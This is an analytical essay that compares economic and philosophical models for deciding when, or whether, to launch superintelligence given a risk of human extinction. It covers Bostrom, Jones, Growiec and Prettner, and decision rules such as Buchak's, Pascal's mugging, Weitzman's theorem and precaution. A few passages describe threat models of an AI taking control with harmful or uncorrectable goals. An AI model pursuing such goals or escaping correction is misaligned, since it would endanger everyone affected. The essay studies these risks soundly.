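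In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and reduces the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15% to 17%. Both changes improve the expected result, but the best plan still leaves roughly a one-in-five chance of extinction. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results affect their decision.

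### Moving fast and then pausing

In the models so far, safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it will improve fastest just after researchers build a system capable of AGI, because they can then study the system itself and use it in their work. In his main example, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about the first four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on.

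If such a system exists today and its risk is 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the fast progress ends. The risk at launch would still be about 10%. If the system would normally arrive in five years, the best plan is to build it immediately, if possible, and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The advice depends on rates of progress that he chose for illustration rather than measured. If the most important safety work is slow theoretical research that people need to finish before AGI is built, then hurrying towards AGI would cut the time available for it.

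The advice to move fast is also easier to follow than the advice to pause, because companies already have strong commercial reasons to move fast. The pause would come just when a finished product was ready to sell. Bostrom estimates that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so a company that paused alone for 1.3 years would probably lose its lead, and the world would get only a few months of extra caution.

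He is wary of longer pauses imposed by governments. They could come too early and discredit later ones, push the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or become permanent. If computer chips kept improving during a pause, AI might advance more suddenly when it ended. But he thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking compliance. The risks of a pause are reasons to design it carefully, and they have to be weighed against the danger of not pausing.

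### Old and young

An average over eight billion people hides large differences in what each stands to gain. In the running case, a year's work cuts the risk from 1.1% to 0.55%. An elderly patient with a 10% chance of dying within the year would gain only about half a percentage point of safety by waiting, so she should want an immediate launch. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying within the year, which is already as low as Bostrom expects her risk to be after a successful launch, so she should want the developer to wait.

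Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst-off would bring forward the best date for launching superintelligence, because people who are old, ill, poor or miserable generally have less to lose and less time to wait. On an opposing view, a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from further years, so the young have far more to lose from a bad launch. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that old age looks unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

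That study shows that old people value their lives, but not that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to extend their own. Bostrom replies that the young also love their parents and grandparents, and that these concerns roughly cancel out. They may cancel out when the choice is between launching this year and launching next year. But extinction would kill the grandchildren as well as the grandparents, and someone who hopes above all that her family will outlive her has no equally strong reason to hurry.

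The average also doesn't show how deaths are distributed. In a footnote, Bostrom says that his risk figure could also be read as the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. In his simple model, a 1.1% chance of killing everyone is therefore no worse than a certainty of killing 87 million people chosen at random. By the same reasoning, a launch that killed 96% of humanity and gave the survivors 1,400 years each would count as an improvement. Most people would call that mass murder, yet anyone who wants humanity to continue should prefer it to a 96% chance of extinction, because it guarantees survivors.

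### Medicine without superintelligence

The case for hurrying is weaker if the people now dying could be saved another way. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, but only after taking the time to do it properly. Meanwhile, researchers could keep working on gene therapy and cancer vaccines, with help from AI built for narrow medical tasks. Dying people could have their brains preserved in the hope that later medicine will revive them. Yudkowsky and Soares add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure.

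The charge of a false dichotomy applies to Bostrom's first model but not to his later ones, in which the launch can wait for years. He also says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most of them could expect to live that long. In another calculation, he assumes the death rate falls to its post-launch level as soon as a system capable of AGI exists. With a 50% risk, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if people discount the future by 1.5% a year instead of 3%.

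But he treats this as a variation and gives no probability for it. His main tables assume that medicine makes no progress against death unless somebody launches superintelligence. Even a modest chance of a breakthrough should lengthen the best wait, especially for younger people. He thinks death rates are more likely to rise than fall when AGI becomes possible, because AI might help people make biological weapons or start a war. If death rates doubled, the best pause for a system with a 20% risk would shrink from 1.3 years to about seven months.

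Brain preservation is a harder case because nobody has ever revived a preserved human brain. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence, which is plausible given their view that a rushed superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. If the probability of catastrophe is 99%, launching is also the worse choice under Bostrom's now-or-never model. But if it is 1.1%, a dying patient who cared only about her own survival would do better with the launch. Much of this dispute is therefore about how likely catastrophe is.

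### Future generations and what people care about

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects most strongly to counting only people alive today. He cares about future generations, as many people do. Bostrom's own earlier work on existential risk gave them enormous weight, and his 2003 paper argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

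Bostrom says that he has left this perspective for future work and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he posted online opens with a warning that other important factors would have to be considered. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions while still spreading them. It is normal for a philosopher to work out what one moral view implies, but the abstract states that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery without adding that this holds only if future people don't count, and a busy policymaker may read no further.

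Häggström also complains that the models leave out what living people want. If you asked an average person what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, he expects they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He adds that Bostrom never mentions consent. Bostrom grants in a footnote that people may care about future generations and that their stated preferences may not match what is best for their own lifespans, but his models leave these concerns out. Häggström is only guessing about the average person, but if he is right, counting people's years of life is a poor way to serve their interests as they see them.

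Including future generations changes the answer in the running case. Suppose the aim is to give humanity the best chance of surviving, so that what matters during a delay is the risk of extinction from other causes rather than the number of people who die. Call that risk *h* per year, and suppose that a successful launch would end it. Waiting then pays until the risk from the launch has fallen to

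$$p^* = \frac{h}{h + r}$$

Let *h* be 0.1% a year, which is more than Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change combined. If safety work halves the launch risk every year, *p*\* is about 0.14%. The developer, starting from 1.1%, should therefore wait about three years, or longer if the other dangers are smaller.

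## Comparing the risk with economic gains

Bostrom's models leave out income. Economists have asked what risk of extinction would be worth taking for a much richer world. Their answers range from about a one-in-three chance to almost none, mostly because they disagree about how much a rich person gains from becoming even richer.

### When to switch the AI off

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that people can switch on and off. While it runs, consumption (what people spend on goods and services) grows at a rate *g* a year, and the AI has a chance *δ* of killing everyone each year. The only choice is how many years, *T*, to run it. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount every year forever.

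Let *u*(*c*) be the value of living for a year at consumption *c*, counting death as zero, and let *c*₀ be consumption today. The aim is to make this as large as possible:

$$e^{-\delta T} \times u(c_0 e^{gT})$$

The first factor is the chance that humanity survives, and the second is how good life is if it does. Running the AI for longer lowers the first and raises the second, and the two effects balance when

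$$v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c} = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

Here *u*′(*c*) is the value of a little extra consumption, so *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI brings an expected loss of life worth *δ* × *v*(*c*) and a gain in consumption of *g*. Running the AI is worthwhile until *v*(*c*) rises to *g*/*δ*.

American policymakers value the life of a typical 40-year-old, who might live another 40 years, at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. People should therefore switch the AI on if *g*/*δ*, the ratio of annual growth to annual risk, is more than about six. If AI brings 10% growth a year, the dividing line is a risk of about 1.7% a year. At a 1% risk the ratio is 10, so they should switch it on, and at a 2% risk it is 5, so they should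 leave it off.

### How quickly extra consumption loses its value

An extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists describe how much more with a number called *γ* (gamma), the curvature of the utility function. If someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when *γ* is 1, a quarter as much when it is 2, and an eighth as much when it is 3.

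A high *γ* makes people more cautious about extinction, because the richer they get, the less they gain from further growth and the more they have to lose by dying. Jones's results for 10% growth are:

| *γ* | Risk per year | Years to run the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
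| 3 | 1% | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2% | 0 | Unchanged | 0% |

The 55-fold gain would be about as large as the present gap between the United States and the poorest countries. With *γ* at 1, that gain is worth a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. But if the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the best choice changes from running the AI for 40 years to never starting it. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up", so no one can use the table to decide whether to build AI.

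He also notes that rich and poor people should disagree about the gamble even when they agree on the risk. When *γ* is 2, a year of life is worth six years of consumption to the average American but only two and a half to someone who consumes half as much. At a risk of 2% a year, the poorer person should want the AI switched on and the average American should not.

### Infinite wealth and longer lives

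The launch in the running case is a single gamble, so Jones's second model fits it better. In this model, society either never uses the AI, and consumption grows at 2% a year, or accepts a one-time risk of extinction for faster growth. He calculates the highest risk worth taking, including in a version where consumption immediately becomes infinite. He also considers an AI that cuts the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

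| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Infinite wealth makes little difference in the cautious cases because when *γ* is above 1, the value of a year of life has a ceiling. On the scale Jones uses for *γ* = 2, a year at today's average consumption is worth 6 and a year with infinite consumption is worth 7, so unlimited wealth makes life only a sixth better. Ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that improvement without any risk.

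Longer lives make a large difference because an extra year of life is worth about as much as the years before it. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, so the average life is worth 50 of today's years with a 1% death rate and about 67 with a 0.5% death rate. That increase would justify a 25% risk of extinction even if nobody became richer. This is why the table's last two columns hardly differ when *γ* is 2 or 3, and why Bostrom, who assumes far longer lives, can justify far higher risks.

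One objection to the ceiling is that it reflects only what money can buy today. Even the richest people couldn't buy antibiotics a thousand years ago, and AI might invent things just as valuable. If its inventions immediately doubled the ceiling for *γ* = 2, the acceptable risk with 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to more than 50%. But life would suddenly have to become more than twice as good as it is now, which is a lot to assume about products nobody has imagined.

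The running case's corrected risk of 1.1% is below every figure in the table, so by this test launching is better than never launching. But if *γ* were 5, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of no more than 0.8%.

The table leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose again that another year's work would halve the risk to 0.55%. With *γ* at 2, 10% growth and no medical gains, a year's delay loses about 0.2% of the total value of the future as Jones measures it, while the extra safety adds more than 0.5%, so the developer should wait. If the launch would also halve the death rate immediately, the loss from delay rises to about 0.6% and launching now is very slightly better, so the case for hurrying depends much more on medical gains than on growth.

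### What it is worth paying to reduce the risk

Jones returned to the subject in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025). This time he assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much people should spend on making it safer.

He starts from the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average American produces in a year (about $85,000). If the danger comes sometime in the next twenty years, spending about 5% of GDP a year could be justified, provided the money reduces the risk enough.

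The 1.1% risk in the running case comes to $110,000 a person, which is how much people should be willing to pay to remove the danger before the launch. The launch may still be worthwhile, since the gains may be worth more.

Jones compares this with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP by reducing economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. Jones grants that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. Another weakness of the comparison is that Covid was visibly killing people, whereas the risk from AI is a disputed estimate of something that has never happened.

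How much to spend also depends on how far the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main example, the risk is 1% over ten years, half of it is avoidable, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Jones had no data on how well such spending works, so he also ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from 0% to 2% along with the other numbers. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations but zero in a third of them, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

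In the running case, correcting for errors in the safety argument raises the developer's risk estimate from 0.1% to 1.1%. With the other numbers in Jones's main example, this would raise the justified spending on prevention from nothing to more than 15% of GDP a year.

The $10 million figure may also be too high for this purpose. The economist Joshua Gans, writing after a conference where economists debated Jones's paper, reports that Judith Chevalier inferred a value of about $750,000 a life from what society spends on protection from asteroids. At that value, removing the 1.1% risk is worth about $8,000 a person, and the best level of spending in Jones's main example falls to zero. But governments may be spending too little on asteroids. If we infer the value of life from what they spend, we could never find that they neglect a danger, because low spending would always count as proof that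 people place a low value on their lives.

### A much stricter limit

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) study AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They think it could produce explosive growth only if people let it make the important decisions, because waiting for humans would slow growth. Getting that growth would therefore mean accepting the risks of an AI in control. The AI might pursue harmful goals from the start, perhaps because its goals leave out something people need, such as fresh water. Its goals might also be good at first but become harmful as the world changes, if they cannot be corrected. Or it might stop working after people had come to depend on it.

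They write the probability of doom as

$$p_1 p_2 p_3 + p_1 p_2 (1 - p_3)\,p_4$$

where *p*₁ is the chance that somebody builds such an AI, *p*₂ the chance that it then takes over, *p*₃ the chance that its goals are wrong from the start, and *p*₄ the chance that nobody can correct them later. If all four are 50%, the total is about 19%. Growiec and Prettner don't claim to know these numbers. They ask how high the risk could be before a planner who cares about everyone should refuse.

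In the main example, growth is 30% a year, *γ* is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3%. With these values, the planner should accept at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. The developer's claimed risk of 0.1% is below this limit, but the corrected 1.1% is above it. If extinction were certain but delayed, building the AI would be worthwhile only if humanity had at least 196 years left. The acceptable immediate risk rises to 45% when *γ* is 1 and falls to about 1 in 87,000 when it is 2.

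Jones, by contrast, would accept a 4.9% risk at *γ* = 2 for much slower growth. The main reason is that Growiec and Prettner place a much higher value on life. They assume life is worth nothing at bare subsistence, and their results imply that consumption is now about 47,000 times that level. At *γ* = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or about $17 million for an average American. Jones's figure is six years of consumption. Using his figure in their main example, with nothing else changed, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

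Jones's figure is better supported, since it comes from what people pay to avoid danger. But that evidence concerns individual deaths. Growiec and Prettner argue that people may reasonably fear extinction more, because when one person dies, others can still have children. This is a good reason to be stricter than Jones, but it doesn't show that we should be seventy times stricter.

They also calculate what removing the risk is worth if nobody can stop AI. Even with *γ* at 1, people should give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Because their income would grow by 30% a year, the remaining eighth would match what they consume today after about seven years. The sacrifice in the first few years would still be enormous, and the calculation assumes that money can buy complete safety, though nobody knows how to achieve it.

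### One planner and shared gains

In all these models, a single planner weighs everyone's welfare. Real developers compete, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rivals who each gain by deploying first, and finds that fear of losing the race can lead them to deploy even when the expected result is a loss. In this model, making a catastrophe worse for everyone doesn't make them wait. A good result for Jones's planner is therefore not evidence that a company that launches has made the same calculation.

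The planner also assumes that everybody gets richer. The result changes if only one person in ten shares in the gains and the others get the 2% growth they would have had anyway. With *γ* at 2 and no medical gains, even infinite consumption for that tenth would justify a risk of only about 0.8%. The launch in the running case would then not be justified, although it easily is when everyone benefits. The other nine-tenths would bear the same danger and gain nothing, so no risk would be worth taking for them.

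### Slower growth and higher risk

Ten per cent growth is about five times the US rate over the past 150 years. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones explains why such growth might be slow to arrive. An economy depends on many linked tasks, and the ones AI cannot yet do hold back the rest. He adds that the harm might come sooner than the benefits, because a criminal needs to break only one link, for instance by using AI to hack the financial system. In his first model, if growth is halved to 5% and the risk stays at 1% a year, people leave the AI off, whatever their *γ*.

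That model also assumes that the economy stops growing when the AI is off. Tom Houlden's extension, *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, written for effective altruists, instead lets consumption grow at 2% a year without AI and spreads the danger over time. With 10% growth from AI, a 1% annual risk and *γ* close to 1, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk from about 31% to 14%. With *γ* at 2 or 3, the best choice is never to switch the AI on. If AI brings 30% growth, allowing for 2% growth without it matters much less, because 2% is small by comparison.

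Houlden also tested a six-month pause that would lower the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. With 30% growth, the pause was worthwhile only when *γ* was low and either the risk fell to 0.9% or people cared more about the distant future. Otherwise the harm from delay outweighed the benefit of lower risk. A pause that halved the risk would look much better, so the result depends on how much safety work can achieve in six months, which he assumed rather than measured.

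The assumed probability of catastrophe matters even more. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses probabilities of 5% to 75% for a period of rapid AI progress with no slowdown. Even 5% is slightly more than Jones would accept for 10% growth when *γ* is 2. At 25%, only longer lives or a very low *γ* could justify going ahead.

Gans doubts that the danger is so large. He takes the usual argument to be that a superintelligence would kill people because they threatened its existence. He replies that society refuses to slow AI down because it is so valuable, so people would have no reason to threaten it, and it would have no reason to kill them. This is a fair reply to that argument, but it doesn't address Growiec and Prettner's worry about an AI that would take the energy and materials people live on. The value of AI in general also doesn't protect any particular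 system, since a company can switch off one model and replace it with a better one.

### People who are not yet born

Jones's main estimates of what to spend leave out future generations. If we count as many future people as are alive now, the best level of spending in his main example rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%.

Jones's earlier paper does include future people, but discounts their welfare. If he discounts it less, the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when *γ* is 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% when *γ* is 3. The launch in the running case would then be too risky at *γ* = 3. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and his planner adds up everyone's welfare. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive has no reason to accept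 a 90% chance of extinction for the sake of a larger population.

Jones also acknowledges that his model, like Bostrom's simple one, treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and he says accounting for that view could lower the acceptable risk.

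## Choosing a decision rule for catastrophic risks

Bostrom and Jones mostly recommend whichever option has the best average result, measured in years of life or in welfare. Someone could accept all their numbers but reject this decision rule and refuse to launch, because she thinks a chance of losing everything should count for more than it does in an average.

To compare the rules on a single scale, let extinction be worth 0, the world without the launch 1, and a successful launch *s*. The risk in the running case is 1.1% after allowing for errors in the safety argument. For now, we assume the world without the launch is safe.

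### Expected utility

Expected utility is an average in which each outcome counts according to how much the chooser values it, rather than how many dollars or years it contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes maximising it as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends. If *x* is the chance of extinction, launching has the higher expected utility when

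$$(1-x)\,s > 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s > \frac{1}{1-x}$$

At a risk of 1.1%, *s* has to be more than 1.011, so success needs to be only slightly better than the world as it is. At a risk of 20%, *s* has to be more than 1.25.

Estimates of *s* vary widely. If only length of life matters, Bostrom's figures of 1,400 years with superintelligence and 40 without it give an *s* of 35, which justifies launching even at a 20% risk of catastrophe. If superintelligence brings unlimited wealth but not longer lives, *s* is about 1.17 when Jones's *γ* is 2, which justifies launching at a 1.1% risk but not at 20%.

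We can also infer *s* from the gambles a person would accept. If she puts *s* at 2, she thinks a coin toss between extinction and success is exactly as good as the status quo. If she would refuse the launch at a 5% risk, she must put *s* below about 1.05. This inference holds only if her caution comes entirely from how she values the outcomes.

### Giving bad outcomes more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks caution can have another source. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak (2012) argues that utilities and probabilities don't settle how far to give up the possibility of something wonderful to be sure of something fairly good. Expected utility theory requires everyone to choose the option with the highest average utility. Buchak lets people decide this tradeoff for themselves, using a risk function *r* that changes the weight of each probability.

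To apply her rule, rank the outcomes from worst to best, with utilities *u*₁ to *u*ₙ. Start with the worst, then add each improvement, weighted by *r* of the probability *p*ⱼ of doing at least that well:

$$REU = u_1 + r(p_2)(u_2 - u_1) + \dots + r(p_n)(u_n - u_{n-1})$$

The function *r* has to rise steadily from 0 for an impossible improvement to 1 for a certain one. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the rule is the same as expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², an 80% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 64%, so a cautious person needs a larger prize:

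$$(1-x)^2\,s > 1$$

In the running case, *s* then has to be more than 1.022. At a risk of 20%, it has to be more than 1.56.

A puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais is one reason to take the theory seriously. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Many of them would also take $1 million for certain over a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that 10% of the utility of $5 million is more than 11% of the utility of $1 million, and the second implies that it is less. Having both preferences is therefore inconsistent with expected utility. The published version of *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2014) gives the condition *r* must meet for the two preferences to be consistent, and *p*² meets it. With that function, someone can have both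 preferences if $5 million is worth between about 1.2 and 3 times as much to her as $1 million.

Buchak's rule is easier to apply to one person's life than to a launch that affects eight billion people with different attitudes to risk. The theory doesn't determine which *r* the developer should use for them. With *r*(*p*) = *p*¹⁰, the required *s* rises to 1.12 at a 1.1% risk and to 9.3 at 20%. A developer who chose *r* after seeing these results could often justify whichever decision it preferred.

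### Pascal's mugging

In the thought experiment philosophers call Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to reward you tomorrow by magic. You think there is a 1 in a trillion chance that he is telling the truth. He offers a reward worth ten trillion wallets, and if you become more doubtful, he offers more. If there is no limit to how much you can value a reward, and your doubts don't grow as fast as his offers, maximising expected utility eventually means handing over the wallet.

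Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. He argues that maximising expected utility will sometimes make people very likely to end up needlessly "poor and on death's door". *Some thoughts on fanaticism* recounts that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed the same rule in 1714. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* adds that our evidence sometimes gives us good reason to round very small probabilities down to zero.

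A cutoff of 1 in 10,000 would not exclude the risk in the running case, because the corrected risk is about a hundred times larger and even the developer's own figure is ten times larger. But a developer could abuse such a rule. Suppose it lists 200 ways the launch could kill everyone and divides the 1.1% equally among them. Each then has a probability of about 1 in 18,000, which is below the cutoff, so by judging them one at a time the developer could ignore the entire 1.1% risk.

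Beckstead and Thomas raise this problem in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2020) and describe a repair. Under the repaired rule, we ignore a bad outcome only if the total chance of doing that badly or worse is below the cutoff. All 200 kinds of extinction are then counted together, so the danger is not ignored. The rule still gives strange results near the cutoff, where saving one life can be better than saving any number of lives with very slightly lower probability.

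They also show that every rule has an unattractive consequence. In their example, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers him a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then one for a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by only a thousandth. After 50,000 trades, the man has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting any more life.

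A rule that accepts every trade is reckless, while one that refuses a trade at some point is timid, because it lets no increase in the prize make up for a slight fall in probability. The only alternative is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first.

A timid rule is harder to defend than it looks. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of working, and saves 1,000 lives if it does. An engineer changes it so that it usually saves 10,000 when it works, but saves only 999 in 1% of those cases. That is clearly an improvement. Each further change multiplies the usual number by ten and saves one person fewer in the unlucky cases. After a thousand changes, the machine saves nobody in the unlucky cases, so it has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people. If every change was an improvement, the final machine must be better than the original,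 but a timid rule can imply that it isn't.

### Why a 1% risk is different

This paradox doesn't justify ignoring a 1.1% chance of extinction. The mugger has to promise an astronomical reward because his story is almost certainly false, whereas few people would board a plane with a 1.1% chance of crashing. The launch in the running case has 87 million expected deaths among people already alive, so the argument against it doesn't depend on counting trillions of future people.

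The paradox matters more to someone who thinks, like LeCun, that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. It also arises when one person's contribution is very small. Suppose a donation lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 billion. Counting only people alive today, it saves 0.8 of a life on average. If we add a quadrillion future people, it saves 100,000, almost entirely because we are counting so many people. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seatbelt is sensible even when a single journey is fairly safe, because the habit reduces a larger overall risk. But it doesn't follow that we should make any sacrifice for a one-in-a-million chance of a huge reward. Donating to a shared effort against a 1% risk seems closer to wearing a seatbelt than to accepting the mugger's offer.

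The mugger's argument can also support a launch. If *s* has no upper limit, a developer can justify a 99.9999% chance of extinction by describing a future more than a million times better than the present. Buchak's rule with *p*² only raises the required multiple to a trillion. Beckstead and Thomas point out that her kind of risk aversion doesn't prevent recklessness, since a large enough prize can make up for any reduction in its weight.

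### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman found that very unlikely disasters can dominate a calculation even without a mugger. He was studying climate change, but his result is general. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) asks how much people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the distant future.

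Suppose future growth follows a bell curve whose width we have to estimate from limited data. The curve may be wider than it looks, so we have to average over bell curves of many widths. The average looks normal in the middle but has fat tails, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls much more slowly than it would under a single bell curve. An extra unit of consumption is also worth more and more as people approach starvation. In the worst cases its value rises faster than their probability falls, so a guaranteed extra unit of future consumption is worth an infinite amount today. Weitzman calls this the dismal theorem. More data makes the extreme cases less likely, but no finite amount of data makes that value finite.

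He gets a finite answer by putting a limit on how bad the worst outcome can be. The limit depends on *λ*, the value of civilisation per person, as a multiple of average consumption. In his example with a fairly typical level of risk aversion, the largest share of consumption worth giving up to avoid a catastrophe of probability *q* works out as

$$\frac{\lambda q}{1 + \lambda q}$$

For a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, the answer is 83% if *λ* is 1,000. If *λ* is 100, roughly what studies of the value of individual lives imply, the answer is 33%. For the running case's 1.1% chance, the answers are 92% and 52%. Weitzman admits that nobody knows the right *λ*, which is why he distrusts calculations that leave out the worst outcomes.

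Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however unlikely it is to hit, which is the same problem as Pascal's mugging. Fat tails produce an infinite loss only if they are very fat or people are extremely averse to risk. Nordhaus adds that the theorem doesn't include any policies. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, knowing that the expected loss from asteroids is infinite wouldn't help us decide what to do.

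He also examined falls in economic output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe falls were common, but not common enough to produce Weitzman's result at normal levels of risk aversion. This evidence is less useful for judging the risk from superintelligence, because a record of wars and collapsing commodity prices contains nothing comparable to it.

Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to his simple basic ideas than to the way he had presented them. The idea that survives Nordhaus's criticism is that a disaster shouldn't be left out of the analysis just because its probability is vague. On the scale used here, extinction is worth 0, so the loss can't be infinite, but much still depends on *s*, which is as hard to estimate as *λ*. A future of permanent misery could be worse than extinction, and then 0 would no longer be the lower limit.

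Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes. He thought none of them was nearly as critical as climate change, though he said this was perhaps "little more than raw intuition". Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement" among the exotic events that deserve attention. Both wrote long before AI systems like those of 2026 existed.

### Maximin and precaution

Maximin compares only the worst outcome of each option and ignores how likely it is. The worst result of the launch is worth 0 and the world without it is worth 1, so under maximin the developer should not launch, whether the risk is 1.1%, 20% or 1 in a trillion. Maximin is absurd as a general rule, because it would stop people from crossing the road to meet a friend.

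The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore uses maximin only under certain conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls. People must have no reliable probabilities, they must care little about gaining more than the safe option offers, and the alternatives must carry the possibility of unacceptable outcomes. The dangers must also be realistic. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that scholars of precaution seem to agree on this last condition despite their other disputes.

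The running case meets the conditions about realistic and unacceptable dangers. Its probabilities are doubtful, since the two 10% figures behind the corrected risk are assumptions. But many people care a great deal about the possible gains, especially if they are dying of something a superintelligence might cure. Gardiner's version is therefore hard to apply without first settling how much better success would be. *There is no core to precaution* criticises Gardiner more generally, arguing that no single rule can capture the variety of sensible precautions, such as those navigators use.

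Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) give a stricter rule in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. If people suspect that an action could cause severe harm to health or the environment worldwide, nobody should take it without "scientific near-certainty about its safety". Those who want to act must prove that the action is safe. The rule is for cases of possible ruin, in which a whole system might fail completely.

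A small risk of ruin becomes large if people keep taking it. Suppose developers launch a series of new systems, each with a 1.1% risk of extinction, and each success makes the world 5% better. Every launch is acceptable under both expected utility and Buchak's rule with *p*². But humanity's chance of survival is 33% after 100 launches and about 1 in 64,000 after 1,000. The devil's bargain has the same structure, with a smaller risk at each step. The danger would be smaller if one successful system made later launches safe, but that would need its own argument.

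The developer in the running case fails the test of near-certainty at either 1.1% or 0.1%. But the test depends on which dangers people consider plausible. Taleb and colleagues think genetically modified organisms threaten global harm, while nuclear power poses a more limited danger. Weitzman thinks a disaster from modified crops is extremely unlikely, because countless mutations have already occurred in nature and only the fittest have survived. Superintelligence has not gone through a similar natural trial, so his argument doesn't apply to it.

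### The danger of doing nothing

The standard objection to strong precaution is that refusing to act can also cause a disaster. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises it in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), arguing that the principle gives no guidance because it forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. In his view, people think it gives clear advice only because they notice some risks and overlook others, including those that regulation creates.

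The objection succeeds against both maximin and the demand for near-certainty. Suppose that without a launch there is a 0.3% chance of extinction from war or engineered disease, and that a successful launch would remove this risk. Extinction is then the worst possible outcome whether or not the developer launches, so maximin doesn't favor either option. Neither option meets the demand for near-certainty, because neither is nearly certain to be safe.

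Expected utility can include the baseline danger *h* directly. Launching now has the higher expected utility when

$$(1-x)\,s > 1-h$$

A baseline danger of 0.3% lowers the required *s* from 1.011 to 1.008, or from 1.022 to 1.016 under Buchak's rule with *p*². The changes are just as small at a 20% risk. So a baseline danger helps the developer's case only a little unless it is about as large as the risk of launching.

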